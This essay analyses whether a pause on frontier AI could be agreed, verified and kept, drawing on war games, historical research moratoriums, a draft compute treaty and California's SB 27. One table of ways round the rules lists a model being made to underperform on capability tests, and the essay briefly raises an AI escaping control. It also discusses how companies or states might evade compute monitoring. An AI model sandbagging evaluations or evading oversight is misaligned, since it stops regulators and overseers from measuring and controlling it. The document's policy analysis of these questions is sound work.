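Tabletop exercises are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. Participants play governments and companies, decide what to do over several turns, and learn from a facilitator what happens next. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 such exercises in writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In one ending, the leading American company races on, and in the other it slows down. The endings illustrate possible choices but don't show how often players made each one.

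*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses policies and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. The game builds up to radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

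Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers, as well as many students. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. The players therefore knew much more about AI than the students in Magdeburg did about climate policy. But few, if any, had held the kind of office they played in the game, and most games took place in Britain or the United States.

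Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players seldom agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and that defections were common even when they did. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator asked each one in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. How easily it could cheat depended on how much work the players had put into verification. Companies in the games often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research.

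Cooperation usually began when a government took control of its companies or formed a partnership with them. Agreements went best when players had recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and set up strict checks. Talks in the last turns, when one side was about to finish, rarely produced terms that satisfied both states. Sometimes the side that was behind launched a cyberattack or a military strike to stop the leader. An agreement could also be undone when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. But the facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so this may reflect the players' ideas about Republicans more than how a Republican president would behave.

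Pausing before AI reached the final level often led to better outcomes, because it gave players time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators call this approach "perhaps less realistic". Its success in the game is weak evidence that a pause would make real AI safer, because the rules reward safety research and a dice roll helps decide whether the final system is safe. A designer who thought safety research was useless could have written rules under which pausing didn't help.

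The rules also favour racing. Teams have their own conditions for winning, and the designers deliberately made technology advance quickly and outrun governments that failed to plan ahead. Players know the game will end in a few hours, so they needn't worry about their reputation or about living with the results. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged what happened in it, and later drew the lessons from their own memories and notes. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account is useful for identifying ways an agreement might fail, but we can't use it to estimate how likely each one is.

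In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players were already worried about AI safety before the game. The incentive to finish first was probably stronger in the game than it would be for people who had to live with the consequences. But some advocates would save a pause for the last moment before AI becomes dangerous, which is when players in these games were least willing to stop.

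## What earlier research moratoriums achieved

Scientists and governments have deliberately stopped research several times since the Second World War. They had careers, grants and weapons at stake, so their conduct is better evidence about real restraint than any game. Some of these pauses lasted until their organisers ended them, others collapsed, and one agreement was secretly violated on an enormous scale.

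### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalled that people feared new plagues, changes to human evolution and irreversible damage to the environment.

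In April 1974 Berg met seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to decide what to do. Their open letter, published in the journal Science on 26 July, asked researchers to hold off on two kinds of experiment until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Other biological research continued. According to *Trust in Science*, the first kind gave self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second joined such pieces to DNA from animal viruses.

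Some scientists thought so much caution was a mistake. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had warned that safety precautions would slow cancer research. In a speech quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said "It behooves us to accept some risk," even if five or ten people died. Bostrom makes much the same argument about the harm done by delay. Many scientists also protested Berg's letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

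The moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended after seven months, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, a principle set out in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, but they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into rules in 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

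Ambitious scientists in a fast-moving field observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments without any inspectors. But it lasted only seven months, most of the scientists depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. There is also no sign that the moratorium prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared Berg's letter with a less successful appeal in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and for a while the others saw little point in withholding their own results.

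### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Nuclear testing is a harder case, because the states that stopped were enemies and the tests helped them build better weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened test-ban talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and promised not to test while they negotiated. They had no treaty or inspectors. The Americans and Soviets hurried through dozens of tests in the weeks beforehand, and the Soviet Union set off two more in early November before it stopped.

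The moratorium then held for almost three years, though it weakened before it ended. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but would give notice before testing. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At Los Alamos, American scientists secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would, and their government didn't count these as tests.

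In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare for new nuclear tests while his diplomats were still negotiating. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful explosion people have ever set off. The United States responded with underground tests within two weeks, but was not ready to begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

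The Soviet Union gained by preparing in secret while the other side waited. Companies could gain similarly from an AI pause that stopped large training runs but let them stockpile chips and make plans for when it ended.

A treaty followed in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would accept two or three. Tests in the atmosphere needed no inspections because other countries could detect the fallout from far away. None of the three original parties has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

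### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. The two are often remembered together, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while states negotiated the convention.

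The United States had already given up its offensive programme unilaterally in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme, and some of them engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked biologists to put off.

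The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it. Even Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American weapons programme, found the meat story plausible until he led an investigation in the city in the 1990s. The scale of the Soviet programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

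The agreement failed almost completely. The Americans kept to it while the Soviet Union used it as cover for a secret programme, and even a fatal accident didn't expose the cheating. The programme didn't win the Cold War for the Soviet Union, so the deception did the Americans little harm. A country that secretly kept developing AI for 17 years might gain much more.

### Dangerous viruses, 2012 to 2026

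In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days.

The pause lasted a year, six times as long as planned, which lends some support to Barnett's fear of extensions, but it did end. In January 2013 the researchers declared that scientists could resume work in countries that had settled their safety rules, and that those in the United States should wait for theirs. Both teams published their results during the pause, so other laboratories could read their methods.

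The next pause began in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories had exposed workers to anthrax. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This is one type of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities in order to study it. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a system for reviewing each proposal. The pause never applied to privately funded work or to laboratories abroad that didn't take American money.

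In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) went further, issuing a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A scientist who fails to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

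The ban may also be too broad. Forty projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in the article that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. A society of American microbiologists warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

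A 60-day pause and a ban 14 years later do not prove that temporary stops become permanent, because funding resumed in 2017 and the ban came only after a pandemic that some people blame on a laboratory.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that later generations inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier, and in 2015 several groups of scientists called for a halt to any attempt to create a child this way. The organisers of an international summit that December declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society, but they had no means of enforcing this.

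In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A few American scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public. Other researchers condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The restraint continued after He Jiankui's experiment. In 2019, Paul Berg joined a call for a worldwide moratorium. A survey published the next year found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. By then, the experiment had produced a third child, but nobody else reported a birth from an edited embryo through 2025.

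A moratorium can evidently survive a small first violation. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment put three children at risk and gave him no lasting advantage over other scientists. But if an AI system could escape everyone's control, the first violation might be enough to cause the harm the moratorium was meant to prevent.

Commercial pressure is also new to this field. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. If the business grows, it will test whether the norm can hold when breaking it is profitable.

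### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right, but life uses only one form of most of them. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in Science that such organisms could cause a catastrophe.

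Several of the scientists who opposed creating mirror organisms were giving up their own goals. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group behind a longer technical report included scientists who had won a $3 million American grant in 2019 to build mirror cells. The group wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance", a conditional stop with no end date, much like the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

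So far, nobody appears to be ignoring the warning against creating mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects in the past. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for it, and the American policy of July 2026 extends its funding ban to mirror organisms. No country had made the work illegal by September 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up after the warning, spent 2025 pushing for a global agreement, according to AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025).

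People who disagree about the size of a risk can sometimes agree on where to pause and assess it. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger of mirror bacteria. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would compete badly and probably wouldn't survive well. But at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), he suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to make proteins, might be a red line.

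The ribosome matters because scientists want to keep working on mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, but this work is also making mirror life easier to build. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could enable more people to build it, and calls for a global forum to define red lines. Better algorithms pose the same problem for a pause on large AI training runs, because they make powerful models easier to build.

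Mirror life is the best current example of researchers stopping before a technology exists. But the temptation to continue is still weak, because nobody can make money from the technology soon. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away.

### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are judgements, and someone else might grade a few of them differently.

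| Case and result | Who had to hold back | Money at stake | Military value | Could others see cheating? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75: held | A small field of scientists | Little at the time | Little recognised | Fairly easily | An international conference |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61: collapsed | Three states | Little | Very high | Large tests yes, small underground ones no | No set condition; talks continued |
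| Nuclear tests above ground, from 1963: held | Three states at first | Little | High, but underground tests were a substitute | Yes, from fallout | No planned end |
| Biological weapons, from 1975: Soviet Union cheated | All member states | Little | Potentially high | Hardly at all | No planned end |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012–13: held | 39 researchers and their teams | Grants | Some | Fairly easily | 60 days, then national safety rules |
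| US virus funding, 2014–17: held | 21 projects | Grants | Some | Yes, for federal projects | A new review system |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015: broken in 2018 | Any skilled laboratory with access to embryos | Small, but growing | Little | Not before a birth | Safety and broad agreement in society |
| Mirror life, from 2024: not yet tempted | A few advanced laboratories | Small | Possible | Unclear | Convincing evidence of safety |

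The most telling comparison is between the 1963 test ban treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Both dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and the same two rivals signed both during the Cold War. The Soviet Union kept the test ban, whose violation everyone would have noticed, but broke the convention. Visibility wasn't the only difference, since the test ban left a substitute for what it prohibited and the convention left none, but the outcome fits the models in which slow detection makes cheating advantageous.

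The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing failed even though only three states had to keep it. Frontier AI development also has relatively few leading participants, which helps, but it combines enormous sums of money with high military value, and none of the moratoriums in the table covered research with both. The parties' ability to detect cheating would depend on how well inspectors can track chips and training runs.

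### Maas's list of paths not taken

Eight cases are a small sample. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a longer list of promising-looking technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In a forum comment, he said the list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more investigation.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) disputes the claim that restraint never happens. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Treaties helped to end American efforts to use the weather as a weapon. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which produced no weapons.

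Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. If 31 states considered building one, 21 of them (about 68%) never did, and if 38 considered it, 28 (about 74%) never did. Many people in the 1960s had expected nuclear weapons to spread to dozens of countries.

Maas thinks people miss such cases because they remember terrible new weapons better than cancelled ones. They also explain restraint away afterwards by assuming that the technology would never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced for it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true. In other cases, states held back because of political infighting or bargaining with each other, and in a few because of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Maas concludes that the record, though imperfect, is better than one would expect from states' narrow interests.

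The evidence supports this modest claim, but only the last group, which Maas calls "a few cases", resembles what advocates of an AI pause want. A treaty could not reproduce, for example, a ministry's decision to cancel a project because of a personal rivalry between two generals.

### Which cases get counted

Some of Maas's examples may not be cases of restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but a simpler explanation is that petrol cars went further and batteries were poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive, and long-range missiles made them hard to justify. If few people wanted a technology, its absence doesn't show whether they could have resisted it.

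AI Impacts, Grace's research group, uses a stricter test. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it counts a case as a "resisted temptation" only if concern about harms that wouldn't soon fall on the decision-maker overcame a strong incentive. The list includes geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which AI Impacts estimates would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on geoengineering and two other cases, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

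Cases like geoengineering are more convincing precedents for an AI pause because the potential benefits were large. But nobody would have collected the trillions from geoengineering as profit, since a cooler climate benefits everyone whether they pay or not, whereas an AI company keeps much of what it earns.

Surviving records also distort the picture. *No True Scotland*, Maas's post on the blog criticalmaas, describes wooden towers up to 700 feet tall that stood near modern Peshawar in the second century. They burned down, while smaller stone buildings survived. Abandoned technologies can disappear from history in the same way, so the count of 160 may be far too low.

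But a longer list wouldn't show how often restraint succeeds. Holding back 160 technologies would be an 80% success rate if people had seriously tried with 200, but only 10% if they had tried with 1,600. Failed attempts are also easy to forget. In 1899, the states at a peace conference in The Hague agreed to a five-year moratorium on dropping explosives from balloons. It expired on schedule. When diplomats tried to renew it in 1907, aircraft were becoming useful, and France, Germany and Russia stayed out. All three bombed from the air in the First World War.

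### Profit and military power

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still say that people give up only what is neither very profitable nor useful in war. The evidence is mixed on the military part of that claim. The balloon ban, the 1958 moratorium and the Soviet programme support it, but the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes count against it, because few things are more useful to a threatened state than a nuclear bomb.

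However, those programmes are a weaker precedent for AI than they seem from the numbers alone. Many of the states that stopped had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the strongest powers put pressure on the rest while keeping their own arsenals. A similar arrangement could stop smaller countries from building frontier AI, but it wouldn't slow the United States or China, which would have to restrain themselves.

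The sceptic has a stronger argument about profit. None of the moratoriums in the table stopped a product that was already earning its makers large sums. In gene splicing, commercial pressure grew quickly once profit seemed possible. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents had earned about $255 million by the time they expired. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results when they realised their mistake and repeated the work with approved material. The safety rules stayed in place as commercial interest grew, but by then they required precautions rather than a halt to research.

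Nuclear power is a partial exception, since governments have restricted or shut down a valuable existing industry. A reader who commented on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objected that politicians would find AI harder to restrict because it pays back much faster. A company can train and release a model within a year and might break even a few years later, while a reactor takes far longer. Maas agrees that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime.

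The 1963 nuclear test ban, the longest-lasting agreement between military rivals, allowed them to keep developing weapons through underground tests and banned only the tests that others could see. An AI pause that let companies keep selling and adapting their existing models would follow that pattern more closely than one that shut down their business. But if the permitted work were as good a substitute as underground testing was, much of the danger would remain.

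## Whether a pause could be measured, checked and kept

The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere lasted partly because other countries could detect the fallout. Large AI training runs leave no fallout to detect, but they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. By the end of 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing limits themselves, and others had drafted rules detailed enough to test on paper.

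| What the rule limits | Example | What an inspector would check | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Where chips are and what they are doing | Better algorithms, which get more from the same compute |
| Share of computing power spent on research | No more than 15% for making AI more capable | Logs of the jobs on a company's chips | Labelling capability research as something else |
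| Time before a new model may help build the next (a waiting period) | No use in AI research for some months | Which models the company's staff and agents use | Getting another company to do the research |
| Measured capability | No model that scores beyond a set level | The test and how the company trained the model | Making the model do badly on the test |

### A draft treaty to limit training

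The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training compute worldwide. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which could admit other states later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

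The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. As a rule of thumb, training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of text would fall just under the limit. The drafters chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

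Governments would first have to find the chips. New ones are easier to track because few companies can make them. To find those already sold, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, spying, electricity-use data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers' tips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters reject voluntary registration because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

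Inspectors would then have to work out whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. At first they would need continuous physical access. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips will eventually make most visits unnecessary, but engineers still have to develop them, and methods for checking chips from a distance were at an early stage in 2025. A pause that began soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors in data centres. In their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, two of the treaty's drafters, list about 400 open questions, including how governments could monitor the chips they already know about. They want governments to build the means of stopping AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", before deciding whether to use it.

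The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

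Counting skilled people is less useful now that AI agents do some of the research. Governments can't interview the agents, but running thousands of them takes chips that inspectors could find. The drafters accept that once a model can automate much of AI research, controls must cover the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive inspections. They thought their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, the plan already needs those extra controls.

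Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. The treaty would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using AI, which means a country that withdrew could start training almost at once. If the treaty dismantled the chip industry instead, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. The drafters chose the more permissive version as a compromise, and admit that they find it hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

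### How large a hidden project could be

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If a run achieves half of that, 16 chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, a quarter of the treaty's upper limit. But they pass the lower limit of 10²² in about two weeks. So someone with a legal set of chips could break the approval rule without giving inspectors a reason to visit.

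About 64 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and they would cost $2 million at 2025 prices and fit in a small room. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months would take about 12,700 chips costing $400 million. The chips alone would draw nearly 9 megawatts, as much as several thousand American homes. Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing a run that size, but a state could afford it and has places to hide it.

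The drafters point out that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, inspectors who accounted for 99.9% of them would still miss 10,000, enough to finish that run in under eight months. Inspectors would also have to find the project quickly, since slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

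If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a limit of L operations allows results that would have taken L × gᵗ operations at the start. The treaty's drafters use a historical estimate of g = 3.

| Years after setting a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute that the same results would have taken at the start | Limit needed to keep results the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
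| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After two years, developers could do within the fixed limit what once took nine times as much computing. The hidden project that needed 12,700 chips would then need about 1,400. After only about 15 months, 16 unmonitored chips running for a year could match the best model the treaty originally allowed. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, so they propose restricting research.

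Progress comes unevenly, not at a steady threefold rate. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a pause could bring about two years' worth of progress at once.

The average may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the research group METR, examines OpenAI's record of its models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. That doesn't give a new value for g, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates these effects by comparing models' capabilities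 with the computing used to train them. If g had risen to 10, a fixed limit would permit a hundredfold improvement in two years instead of a ninefold one.

Companies can also improve a model after its first stage of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of that stage were becoming less effective as companies turned to models that reason for longer before answering. A treaty could count later training towards the limit, but a limit on training wouldn't cover the extra computing a model uses when it answers.

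### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026. The bill would let companies keep training frontier models but slow the research behind them. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main rules, which would start on 1 April 2027. Both would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

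One rule would cap the percentage of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other would impose a waiting period, which the bill's analysts call a deployment lag, after a company last changed a new model's parameters. During that period, the company could test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate AI research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

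Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, by a year. A simpler calculation gives a similar delay. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. Capping that share at 15% would cut this research to less than a quarter of its former size. If the company's stock of chips doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the research would return to its old size after about 13 months and then grow as quickly as before. A cap at a fixed percentage therefore causes only one delay, and legislators would have to lower the percentage to extend it.

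The cap is easier for companies to accept than a closure because they could earn money from the computing power they took away from research. In another of Larsen and Dean's examples, cutting capability research to 19% of computing power raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose AI agents need three months to build each model, the wait is also three months, and work on the next model can't start until the wait is over. The wait then doubles each cycle from three months to six. If the agents later need only one month, it quadruples the cycle from one month to four. The real effect would be smaller because companies would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

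Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list many flaws in it. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither rule covers these models, so a company might do its research with a new model just below the threshold. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform the larger, older models that the company could use after waiting several months. That would require much faster progress than the historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, six months of progress cuts the compute needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of only 1.7, and matching a six-month-old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would require a factor of 10. But even at the historical rate, the exemption would cover better models every year. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or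 revising it.

A company could also leave the research to a start-up that buys access to its new model. The start-up could use the model for AI research without waiting, and its computing wouldn't count towards the company's cap. The company might then get the results. The $1 billion test counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might escape the cap altogether.

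The bill measures computing power in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's counted operations come from chips that are twice as useful for research as the rest. If the company does all its research on the better chips, it can report using 20% of its operations for research while using 27% of its useful computing power.

Larsen and Dean propose a way to check such figures. For every job on its chips, the company would record who ran it, which chips it used, how long it ran and whether the results went into training. Software and staff would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and an independent auditor would check the result. This needs no new hardware, but the sorting takes judgement. They would count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. That closes a loophole,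 but under a tight cap some safety research would have to compete with product research for computing power.

According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, SB 27 would require monthly reports, but independent checks on them would not have to begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit. The fine for each violation would be up to $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company that spends billions on research might be willing to pay.

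From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could slow AI in other ways or make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this power could extend to absolute limits on capability. It might let officials fill some of the bill's gaps, if they acted in time. Lifland and colleagues mostly expect AI that surpasses human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, and fear the bill will do too little, too late.

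### Limiting what a model can do

Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on capability also covers gains from better algorithms, but capability is hard to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and note the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

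OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this test, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A small change in loss can therefore correspond to a very large change in what models can do.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

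Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the effort, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after the first stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's post that compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

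| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores well below o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

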